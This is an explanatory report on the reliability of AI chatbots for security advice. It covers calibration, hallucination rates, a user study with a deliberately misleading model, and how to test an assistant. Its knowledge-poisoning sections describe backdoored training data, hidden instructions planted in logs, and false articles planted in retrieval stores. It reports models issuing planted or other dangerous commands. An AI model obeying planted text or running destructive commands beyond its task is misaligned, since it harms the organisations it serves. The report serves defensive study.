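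Acting quickly can also backfire when an intruder hasn't done obvious damage yet. The 2020 advisory recommends saving evidence first and avoiding anything that reveals the investigation, while CISA's ransomware checklist recommends isolating affected systems immediately. The advice differs because in a ransomware attack the files are already being encrypted. Even then, CISA advises isolating systems in a coordinated way, because an intruder who sees one computer go offline may release ransomware on the others. Delaying isolation to watch an intruder is also dangerous, since they may reach more systems, and Nelson and colleagues recommend discussing that strategy with lawyers first.

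Firms can make some of these decisions in advance. Nelson and colleagues note that people choose containment steps more easily and quickly when the criteria are already set, and suggest letting security software quarantine malware or isolate an infected computer automatically. The surveying firm could write down which computers anyone may unplug without asking, who can approve shutting down the rest, and the phone numbers of its insurer and IT contractor. It should keep this list on paper, because an attack may encrypt a digital copy.

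## Confident wrong answers and whether people notice them

In the ransomware example, the plan's advice to wipe the computers and connect the backup was worded as confidently as its advice to unplug the computers. An answer is overconfident if it expresses more certainty than is justified. Sometimes the chatbot gives a number that is too high, such as "90% sure", but more often it just uses a firm tone.

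Anyone with enough graded answers can check whether a chatbot's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 73 of them are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 17 percentage points, and a user who expected 10 wrong answers got 27.

Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by confidence, measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps with more weight on larger groups. If the same chatbot also gave 300 answers at 60% confidence and 177 of them (59%) were right, the gap in that group would be one point. The average would then be (100 × 17 + 300 × 1) / 400 = 5 points, which looks good, although the answers people are most likely to act on have a gap of 17 points.

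A firm tone is harder to check for accuracy than a stated probability. Researchers could count how often answers containing "definitely" are right, but a security answer usually makes several claims in the same tone, and only one of them may be wrong.

### Calibration on security questions

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured calibration on an analyst's task. They gave three models 350 real reports about hacking groups, averaging about 3,000 words, and asked them to extract the group's name, the start date of its campaign, the CVEs it exploited and how it got in. GPT-4o found 87% of the CVEs, but a third of those it listed were wrong. Reports often mention other attacks, so an analyst who trusted the list might patch flaws that the group never used.

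The researchers calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers, which chatbot users don't normally see. The calibration error was 28 points for CVEs, 25 for campaigns, 16 for group names and 13 for attack methods. When GPT-4o was given only a group's name and description, the errors ranged from 13 to 47 points. The other two models didn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers couldn't test their calibration.

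The paper calls the models overconfident, but this measure counts both overconfidence and underconfidence. GPT-4o got 87% of the group names right, so even if it had been 100% sure of every name, it would have been only 13 points overconfident. Its error was 16 points, so if both figures cover the same answers, it must have been underconfident about some of them.

The clearest case of overconfidence came after the researchers trained GPT-4o further on examples of the task. When asked to name from memory the CVEs a group had used, it got almost none right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 91 points, so it must have been about 91% confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

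Repeating each question ten times wouldn't have exposed most of these errors. Overall scores varied by at most two points when the models read a report and by at most six when they relied on memory.

All three models date from 2024 and are now old. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 16 to 27 points in four models' stated confidence, though its questions were not about security. Two 2026 security studies found similar problems but did not measure calibration. In Topcuoglu and colleagues' scam test, the best model, which also dates from 2024, seldom admitted uncertainty. In Konala and colleagues' test, models that claimed to follow a security standard wrote no safer code than models that made no such claim.

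### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its current test has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

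Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong, partly right and declined ones. It leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all answers were wrong. The table shows the results for 100 questions, calculated from the company's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
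|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |

Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers than Carbon and seven more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true when someone asks for a bank's phone number, but not when they wonder how a virus got its name.

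These rates can change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The test doesn't cover security as a subject. It also measures what a model remembers, so a chatbot that searches the web first may guess less.

### Teaching a model to hold back

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, but Artificial Analysis subtracts a point for each wrong answer in its main score for this test, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. That penalty is still lenient for security, because a model that is 60% sure of a bank's login address would raise its expected score by giving it.

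Training can also reward models for saying "I don't know" when that is appropriate. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a method that does this for models that answer from documents. The method also encourages correct answers and discourages wrong answers and needless refusals. Without the penalty for needless refusals, a model could do well by never answering.

Another option is to leave the model as it is and add a program that shows an answer only when the model's confidence is above some cut-off. The program first has to adjust the confidence figure. In the simplest version, if answers at 90% confidence are right 73% of the time, the program treats 90% as 73%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an adjusted figure based on the models' word probabilities was off by only 3 to 11 points.

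The adjustment may not carry over to new kinds of question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar material. A cut-off that works for trivia may therefore fail for questions about router settings. A company running a security chatbot would need to set its cut-off using graded security answers.

The same paper distinguishes the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly from the share of its answers that are wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, these are 5% and about 8%. A chatbot can lower the first figure just by declining more questions, but someone who has received an answer needs the second figure to know how likely it is to be wrong.

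If the user has the missing fact, asking for it is better than declining to answer. Whether a laptop needs encryption may depend on whether it holds an employer's files, which the owner can easily say. A test made up of single-turn questions can't measure how much asking would help.

### Fifteen people and a chatbot that gave bad advice

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested whether people notice bad security advice while acting on it. They told 15 people who knew Windows but were not security professionals that they were trying out a new security chatbot. Each person had to set up a work laptop, which was simulated on a server. The five tasks were choosing a password and setting up the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and automatic screen lock.

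The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model. One gave sound advice during the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers switched to the other version without the participants' knowledge. It gave bad advice, often with a false reason, such as that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. The order of the tasks varied, so six people got bad advice on each one. After every task, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers sorted the ratings into trust and distrust, using comments and logs to classify ratings of 3.

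| Task | Bad advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |
| Encryption | Leave the disk unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run more than one program at once | 4 | 2 |

Participants most often noticed that the advice on screen locks was wrong. They didn't need technical knowledge, because anyone can picture a stranger using an unlocked laptop. Most also doubted the advice on encryption, since leaving company data unprotected sounded wrong even to people who didn't know how encryption works.

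The advice to run more than one antivirus program fooled the most people because the false reason for it, that one program might catch a virus another missed, made sense to them. One participant called this "a smart move". But two programs that monitor the same files can interfere with each other. One of the people who distrusted the chatbot had learned to use only one antivirus program at a time. Another distrusted it because of the brands it recommended and didn't mention the real mistake.

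Few participants understood what a firewall port does. Their task required sending and receiving text files, and ports 20 and 21 are for FTP, an old, unencrypted way of transferring files, so opening those ports may have seemed reasonable.

### Following advice they doubted

Lit and colleagues report that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, but also that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks using the bad advice. These figures are hard to reconcile, because eight people with two tasks each already account for 16, leaving none for the other four. Depending on how the researchers counted partial compliance, people followed the bad advice on between half and two thirds of the tasks.

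Noticing a problem often did not lead participants to a safe choice. One had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them, having never set up a firewall. Another, who disliked AI, opened ports 20 and 21 and later wrote that they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer. A third asked the chatbot several times for a good password, got suggestions such as "hope" and "light", and then combined a person's name with a pet's.

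Correct directions made people trust the advice more, even when the advice was bad. One participant rated the chatbot higher after it recommended turning off the screen lock and gave accurate directions to the setting. Another lost all trust in the chatbot after looking in the wrong program and not finding the firewall settings, although the directions were correct. People can see at once whether a button exists, but not whether pressing it is a good idea. Wrong directions are the warning sign users notice most easily, and they may lose it if chatbots get better at describing menus.

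But participants trusted the good chatbot more often than the bad one, on 34 of the 42 tasks they rated (81%) compared with 11 of 28 (39%). Five of the eight tasks on which they distrusted the good chatbot concerned screen locks, for which it had suggested delays of 30 or even 45 minutes, so their distrust was mostly deserved.

With six people per task, one person changing their mind would move a result by 17 percentage points, so the order of the tasks in the table is uncertain. Participants also couldn't use the internet, whereas at home they might have searched for "two antivirus programs" and found the mistake within a minute. They had instructions to finish each task based on the chatbot's advice, and they worked on a laptop that wasn't theirs while researchers watched, which probably made them more compliant. Lit and colleagues reply that an employee whose company provides a chatbot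 is under similar pressure. That is fair for workplaces, but it doesn't apply to someone asking about their own phone.

Because the study used a deliberately altered model, its results are harder to apply to ordinary chatbots. Few current chatbots would recommend a three-letter password, so people usually get wrong advice less often than the participants did. The wrong advice they do get is likely to be subtler and harder to catch. The good chatbot made some mistakes of this kind, such as suggesting a second antivirus program for manual scans, and nobody who received that advice questioned it.

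### Explanations, warnings and sources

Looking for a reason helped people in the study reject advice only when the reason was missing or weak. One participant asked why the screen lock should be off, got no good answer and gave the chatbot the lowest rating. But a plausible false reason made the antivirus advice more convincing. Language models are good at producing plausible reasons, so an explanation is most useful when it contains something the user can look up.

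General warnings also have limited value. A warning under every answer doesn't help anyone decide which answer to check. The participant who disliked AI was already as suspicious as any warning could have made them, and still opened the ports. Lit and colleagues cite a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues in which people worried that chatbots might give them false information but thought it was unlikely to happen to them.

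A more specific warning could state how often the chatbot is right. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Lit and colleagues summarise, the stated accuracy of a prediction program affected people's trust, but much less once they had seen how it performed. People rarely find out whether security advice worked, so a stated accuracy might influence them for longer, and they might not notice if it was too high.

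Lit and colleagues recommend that company chatbots cite sources by default, preferably the company's own policies, and show advice separately from step-by-step instructions, but they didn't test either idea. A citation lets people check an answer only if they open the page and understand it, and security pages are often hard to understand. The page may also be unofficial, like most pages that assistants cited for phone numbers in Seer Interactive's test. A link to a bank's own site is useful evidence for its phone number, but a directory link may only make a wrong number look official.

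### Whether experts are better at catching errors

Lit and colleagues' results suggest that people catch errors best when they already know the answer. If that is generally true, the people who most need advice are the least able to check it. Someone who doesn't know that two antivirus programs can clash, for example, has no reason to object when told to install both.

Some results don't fit this claim. Participants noticed that the encryption advice was wrong without knowing much about encryption, because they could reason about the risk. Passwords are the most familiar of the five subjects, yet at least two people who distrusted or doubted the advice still ended up with weak passwords. Lit and colleagues write that most people trusted the password advice, but their table shows that three distrusted it and two trusted it.

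Participants with general technical jobs did not consistently spot bad advice. A software engineer in the study rejected the bad advice on both passwords and antivirus software. Another software engineer and a junior developer both trusted the firewall advice but questioned the encryption advice.

The study excluded security professionals, and the evidence about them is mostly indirect. Security operations staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues feared over-reliance, but the interviewers had raised it as one of five risks, so the interviews may exaggerate how much it worries staff day to day. Many also felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the models. Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Klemmer and colleagues in which software professionals used AI assistants for security work despite their concerns, much like the earlier participants who opened ports they had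 doubts about.

Expert knowledge can also be out of date, as it was for the professionals who called NIST's password advice harmful. A good test would give professionals and ordinary users the same answers, some with planted errors, and count the errors each group caught and the correct advice each group rejected.

Practitioners can test a configuration before relying on it, even when they don't know the right answer. Ordinary users can rarely test advice like this, but they can call a bank on a number they already have or read the software maker's own page. Participants in the study couldn't check the advice, so the study can't show how many of those who doubted it would have checked it.

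## Planted falsehoods in the sources a model reads

The chatbot in Lit and colleagues' study gave bad advice because the researchers had trained it to. An outsider can sometimes get a similar result without changing the model, by planting false material in something it reads, which researchers call knowledge poisoning. Fake packages and login pages exploit names that a chatbot invents, but knowledge poisoning works even on a chatbot that reports its sources faithfully.

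Planted material can reach a model through its training data, the documents it retrieves to answer a question, or the text it processes for a task, such as logs, support tickets and emails. A falsehood from training stays in the model until someone retrains it. A false document in a retrieval store does harm until someone deletes it, and a false log entry usually affects only the analysis of that log.

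### Training data

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, further trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to dismiss genuine alerts about one user. An intruder who took over that user's account could then work without the model raising the alarm. The researchers warn that a model biased this way can look like an improvement on the original. A test on a random sample of alerts might well miss the problem, since few would concern that user.

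An attacker needs a way into the training data, which is difficult if a company keeps that data private, but anyone can publish on the open web. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026) reports that a Moscow-based network known as Pravda published millions of articles so that AI models would absorb its claims. In a March 2025 audit, the leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. Those claims were propaganda, not security advice, and the audit's count of answers doesn't show whether the chatbots learned them in training or found them by searching.

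### Logs, tickets and emails

Outsiders can get text into an organisation's logs. When someone tries to log in, the server may record whatever they typed as a username, which can include a sentence meant for the model that will read the log. They can plant text in tickets and emails too. The planted text is often a hidden instruction to the model rather than a false fact.

For *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, analyse artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks. They added four types of hidden text to those entries. Two types almost never worked, and one of these was direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, the main worry in older research. The most effective type made the model label 68% of the attacks harmless.

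Summaries were easier to corrupt. One type of hidden text corrupted 96% of them without defences, and 38% even when the model had to choose from fixed wordings. The model usually left the attack out or played it down rather than explicitly calling it harmless, so a program that only looked for the label "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The paper reports that its strongest defence cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. These averages include the two types of attack that hardly ever worked. For the other two, the defence cut the rate from about 51% to 24%, so an attacker who used only those would still have succeeded about one time in four.

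A hidden instruction can do more damage if the model can run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants for fixing cloud systems. Each read 32 planted logs and reports five times, and the test software intercepted every command before it ran. The last column shows how often a model tried something dangerous after reading harmless logs.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued it when told not to carry out fixes | Issued a dangerous command after harmless logs |
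|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the model to report its findings without making repairs worked for every model except Llama. Giving the assistant no tools that can change anything is safer, because hidden instructions then have no such tools to trigger. Shah also recommends that a person confirm every command that would change a system.

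A model could detect the attack and still issue dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command and flagged the hidden text in 72% of runs, but it issued a different dangerous command in 19% of runs. It issued no dangerous commands after reading harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it.

Of the filters sold for this purpose, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both recognised the same texts when they appeared outside the logs. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect this kind of material.

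### One false document

Early research on retrieval used general-knowledge questions. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to collections of millions of documents and got the answer they wanted more than 90% of the time. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 in *TRIS*, and it succeeded for 64% to 87% of questions. The models in both studies are now outdated, and the questions were trivia, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

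In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to security work. They built an agent, a model that can use tools, and gave it a private store of 8,651 articles explaining how particular security flaws work. The agent had to work out how to exploit a flaw, as security teams do to check whether their own systems are vulnerable. The researchers then planted a single false article about that flaw.

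The study tested the agent on 11 practice challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities, with models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. To compare the families, it ran nine of the challenges on each of GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and five on Claude, with no correct article available alongside the false one. The models adopted the false claim in all 23 runs. In four of the nine challenges, the agent dismissed a real flaw as harmless, which is the most dangerous outcome for a defender. In the other five, it tried a method that couldn't work or made mistakes with the right one.

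The 23 runs show the worst case, since the researchers arranged for the false article to have no competing source. Most of the challenges also came from a Korean site with few English explanations, so the models had little other knowledge to draw on. The models adopted fewer false claims when they had some competing evidence, and none when that evidence was strong.

### The verification boundary

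Park and colleagues explain these results by whether the model has something it can use to refute a claim, and they call the dividing line the verification boundary. Suppose the owner of a home security camera hears about a new flaw, pastes the camera's settings into a chatbot and asks whether the camera is at risk. The chatbot searches the web and finds a planted page.

| How the chatbot could check the claim | A planted claim | What the models did with such claims |
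|---|---|---|
| Against the material in front of it | Remote access is off on this camera (the pasted settings show that it is on) | Rejected nearly all |
| Only from what it learned in training | The camera's login page uses HTTPS, so it can't be a fake | Depended on the model |
| Not at all | Last week's update already blocks the attack | Adopted nearly all |

Better models have more knowledge, so they can reject more claims in the middle row. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected several claims that its predecessor, Opus 4, had adopted. In rejecting one about Redis, a widely used database program, it cited specific details of how Redis works.

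But a better memory doesn't help with updates newer than the model's training data. In the tests on real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous older flaws, including Log4Shell. Of the false claims about eight flaws published after its training ended, it rejected only the one about Redis and adopted the other seven.

One of those seven flaws was CVE-2025-53770, the SharePoint vulnerability for which Microsoft and CISA changed their advice. The false claim was about a protection in how SharePoint handles incoming data. An administrator who received an answer based on that claim might decide to delay the patch.

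The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to levels partly by looking at which claims the model had adopted, which helps explain why the "uncheckable" claims were the ones it adopted. Classifying the claims before any model saw them would be a stronger test.

Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on what it can see. In the comparison between models, all three families accepted a false claim about SQLite, another database program. In a full run with tools, the agent found code that contradicted the claim and rejected the claim. Agents could catch more false claims by checking which version of a program is installed or testing how it behaves, but none of the tested agents tried this.

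Newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The newer models' training data probably covers the flaws of 2025, so a fair repeat of the study would need flaws from the past few weeks.

### Why security is exposed

People ask about a vulnerability most urgently when it is new, which is also when the fewest sources exist. The vendor's advisory may be two paragraphs long, NIST may never add its own analysis, and independent researchers may not have published anything, so a false article competes with few other sources. Park and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes to write each of their false articles, and one article can mislead every agent that retrieves it.

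Attackers also know about some threats before anyone else does, because they create them. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, imagined an attacker who publishes a blog post calling a web domain harmless before using it to spread malware, when no honest source could yet contradict the post. They put such a post in a store of about 300 excerpts from security reports and news. When asked about the domain, the model answered that it was benign.

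Asking an analyst to read the documents may not help. Jia and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which people could not tell AI-written threat reports from real ones, whatever their background.

### What the defences can do

Researchers have studied attacks more than defences. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning was the largest topic in research on retrieval security, at 28.4% of the literature, while general defences made up 14.9%.

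**Asking the model to verify.** Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it couldn't. On five challenges where it had adopted the false claim every time, adoption fell to zero in four and to about zero in the fifth. In these challenges the agent could rely on source code instead. With a new vulnerability there may be no other source, so the instruction can make the model admit that it doesn't know but can't supply the right answer. For the camera owner, "I can't confirm that the update fixes this" would still be much better than false reassurance.

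Park and colleagues report that retrieving several documents substantially reduced adoption of planted falsehoods when at least one document was correct, but they give no figure. This can't work when none of the sources is correct.

Jia and colleagues' AuthRank scores sources with a method adapted from PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A language model judges which documents build on earlier ones, and each document passes 85% of its score to the documents it builds on. In a store of 300 documents, a document that no other document builds on scores 0.15 / 300 = 0.0005. If ten such documents build on the same report and nothing else, the report scores 0.0005 + 0.85 × 10 × 0.0005 = 0.00475, more than nine times as much. The final score also accounts for a document's age and its authors' earlier work.

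With these scores, the model stopped calling the attacker's domain benign and answered that it didn't know. Jia and colleagues also planted ten false passages about each of five facts on hacking groups. The model answered four of the five questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search had found only planted passages. On a larger set of general questions, the scores improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases.

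But an honest warning from a newcomer also starts with a low score. The first person to report a new attack is often the most useful source, and Jia and colleagues did not measure how many such reports their method would suppress.

Bin Munir and colleagues' filter discards documents that differ from the majority or look artificial. It cut the success rate of the general-knowledge attacks from 64–87% to 3–14%. An attacker who knew about the filter and reworded the false documents still succeeded 32% of the time on one set of questions. An extra check, which compares each document with the model's answer from memory, cut that to 15% but took 16 to 19 seconds per question.

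That extra check would probably do little for a new vulnerability, because the model has no answer from memory to compare with and the filter keeps any document it can't judge. If most of the documents on a topic are false, keeping the majority could make things worse.

In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a tampering detector and tested it on an assistant that advises programmers from 40 security rules. They corrupted 12 of the rules in different ways and asked the assistant about all 40 before and after the change. The counts follow from the percentages they report.

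| Change to the rules | Corrupted cases caught, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 68 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant instruction to give unsafe advice | 12 | 2 |
| Altered name or number | 7 | 17 |
| Added contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| Subtly weakened advice | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of these | 1 | 0 |

The detector's F1 score for blatant instructions was 92%. Its accuracy for subtle weakening was 85%, but a program that labeled every case clean would also score 85%, because 68 of the 80 cases were clean. With the mixture, the detector missed 11 of the 12 corrupted cases.

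The number of misses may be slightly overstated, since the researchers counted a corrupted rule as missed even if the assistant never retrieved it. They also didn't test whether the assistant would have repeated the bad advice. Still, only someone who knows the right setting can spot a rule that recommends a slightly weaker one. A company with a small collection like this one could keep an approved copy and regularly compare the two, which would reveal even a single changed word.

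Restricting a model to trusted publishers is the strongest practical defence, according to Park and colleagues, but it makes the model less useful for new threats. The restriction does little harm when the flaw is well known, such as Log4Shell. If the flaw was published yesterday, the model may be left with only the vendor's notice, and it should then pass the decision to a person.

### Cases outside the laboratory

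Fake customer service numbers are the best-documented case of planted information that AI systems pass on. Several reports describe travellers and other customers who lost money this way. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three researchers found active campaigns against 374 brands, including airlines and banks, with thousands of new posts a day, some of them on government and university websites. The number of targeted brands does not measure how many people called a fake number.

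Comparing several sources can fail against these campaigns, because a chatbot can find the same fake number on a dozen sites. Deleting the posts isn't enough either, since chatbots can still read archived copies.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fall outside its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because it couldn't reproduce the answers, which vary from one query to the next. That is a poor reason to close it, because a fake number that appears in one answer out of ten would still reach about a tenth of the people who ask.

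Malicious downloads are probably a second case. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that infected computers to mine cryptocurrency. The victims were looking for popular system tools, and the attack relied mostly on manipulated search results. In April 2026, Microsoft also found cases in which chatbots had recommended the attackers' sites. Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* reports that this finding rests partly on traffic data that pointed to chatbots as a possible source of visitors, so the evidence that the sites were malicious is stronger than the evidence that chatbots sent people there.

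Criminals also plant material for programmers. Information Security Buzz reports that Netcraft found a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, that sent users' money to the attacker. Netcraft also counted more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at cryptocurrency users, many disguised as product documentation. These attacks are real, but they don't show how often chatbots have repeated the planted material.

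Shah also describes a case involving a real product, in which attackers tampered with an extension for Amazon's programming assistant, Amazon Q Developer, and inserted a hidden instruction to delete stored data and shut down servers. Amazon published a security bulletin about it in 2025. The attackers changed the software itself, so the case doesn't show that anyone has hijacked an assistant through its logs.

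Other cases are less relevant to security advice. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports the FBI's allegation that a man used manipulated Google summaries to pass as an American football player and, with a partner, took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

Planted fake support numbers are well attested, and malicious download links have probably been planted too. None of these incidents involved false advice about a vulnerability or a setting, which is what Park and colleagues planted, and there appear to be no well-attested cases of it elsewhere. Material that could lead a model to give such advice does exist, since earlier researchers whom Park and colleagues cite found fake and malicious code in public collections of exploits.

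The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A customer who calls a fake number soon notices that money is missing, but an administrator who leaves a server unpatched because of a planted article may not discover the break-in for months, and would then have to work out which document the model had read.

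## Testing an assistant and deciding what it may answer

People can ask a public chatbot almost anything, but an organisation that offers an assistant to its staff or customers can decide which questions it answers, what it must look up first and when it hands over to a person. Suppose a credit union with 200 employees and 40,000 members wants one assistant to answer both groups' security questions.

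### Sorting the questions

The credit union can learn what people ask from its helpdesk emails and call notes. For each kind of question, it should work out how much harm a wrong answer would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the answer can be checked without relying on the model. A second chatbot is a weak check, since models often make the same mistakes.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Can anyone undo it? | Available check | Handling |
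|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does two-factor authentication do? | Low | Yes | Many public pages | Answer |
| Where in the app do I turn on login alerts? | A few wasted minutes | Yes | The current help page | Answer with a source |
| What is your fraud line's number? | A member's savings | Often not | The credit union's own list | Answer with a source, copying the number from the list |
| Is this text about my card from you? | A member's savings | Often not | The record of texts sent | Answer after a tool check |
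| Can you tighten these server settings? | An outage or an exposed server | Usually | A scanner and a test server | Answer after a tool check |
| Does yesterday's flaw affect our mail server? | A break-in | No | The installed version and the vendor's notice | Answer after a tool check, or pass to a person if the notice is unclear |
| My files won't open and there's a ransom note. | The organisation's data | Not if someone wipes a disk | None that is quick enough | Pass to a person, after advising the employee to disconnect the computer |
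| I think my husband put a tracker on my phone. How do I remove it? | Violence | No | None | Pass to a person, after warning that removal may alert him |

The model shouldn't write the fraud line's number. Ordinary software can insert it from the list, which rules out an invented digit. Unlike public chatbots, the assistant can check a message against the record of texts. But a criminal can copy the wording of a real text, so even when the record matches, the reply should send the member to the app, not the link.

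The last question is the hardest to sort because it can look harmless. "How do I stop my phone sharing my location?" may come from someone who dislikes advertising or from someone hiding from a partner. The assistant should ask who the person is worried about before it gives any steps, and the credit union should test whether it does.

If the assistant gets 2,000 questions a month and passes a tenth of them to the helpdesk, staff will need about 33 hours a month to answer them at ten minutes each. Someone also has to answer the phone outside office hours, for example when a member reports a stolen card at midnight.

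Government agencies recommend a similar order for AI agents, which act through tools. A May 2026 guide to adopting agents, from CISA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and keeping people in charge of high-impact or irreversible actions, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that only gives advice, because a worried member may carry out its instructions within a minute.

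### Building a test set

A good score on a public test is not enough. HelpBench leaves out questions that depend on a software version, and no public test covers the credit union's own phone numbers and rules. The credit union should therefore collect a few hundred real questions to test the assistant on, removing names and account numbers but leaving any muddled wording as it is.

The questions should also vary in the ways that real ones do. In each topic, Meiklejohn and colleagues required at least ten short, ten medium and ten long questions. They also required at least ten that mentioned a precaution the person had already taken and ten that didn't. The credit union should add some harder cases:

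- the same question in several wordings, since rewording raised the error rates in Chen and colleagues' test
- questions that leave out a fact the assistant needs
- questions whose right answer changed in the past few months
- questions the assistant should pass to a person
- conversations in which a member insists that a scam is genuine
- a false document planted in a copy of the assistant's files

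One person should write the rubric for each question and another should check it, as in HelpBench. Every item needs a source and a date, because experts can share an outdated belief, as the professionals who rejected NIST's password advice did.

Rubrics usually add up points, which can hide a dangerous mistake. For example, if a member asks whether a text about a blocked card is genuine, an assistant that gives good advice but adds a wrong phone number could still score well.

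| Rubric item | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against using the link | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends the app or the number on the card | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how to lock the card | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't call the text genuine without checking | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't ask for a password or code | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't give a phone number that is missing from the credit union's list | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 20 |

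The answer scores 80%, close to the HelpBench average of 82%, but a member who calls the wrong number may lose their savings. The credit union should fail any answer that breaks one of the last three items. It can then report the share of answers that failed and the average points of those that passed.

The list of failures should also include some omissions, such as leaving out a safety warning when explaining how to remove a partner's tracker. But the list should be short. If an answer can fail for being wordy, most answers will fail for minor reasons and the failure rate won't measure harm.

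An LLM judge can mark the answers first, preferably one from a different company than the assistant, since models may score their own answers higher. Meiklejohn and colleagues improved their judge by having it explain each mark and rewriting its instructions wherever its reasons differed from theirs. People should still read every answer the judge fails and a random sample of those it passes.

The credit union can also mix in 50 replies written by its own helpdesk staff, without telling the markers which ones they are. This would show whether the assistant is better or worse than the help members get now. The credit union should also withhold about a third of the questions from whoever adjusts the assistant, because tuning it to the whole test set will inflate its score.

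### How many trials are enough

A test can come out clean by luck. If an assistant gives harmful answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same result when the number is large. The last column is based on an assumed 2,000 answers a month from the assistant.

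| Trials with no harmful answer | Rate that is still possible | Harmful answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 362 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The real rate may be far lower than the limit, but the test can't show that. The limit also applies only to the whole mixture of questions. If the 300 trials cover ten topics equally, each topic has only 30. Even with no harmful answers in the 30 trials about scams, the assistant could still answer almost one in ten scam questions harmfully.

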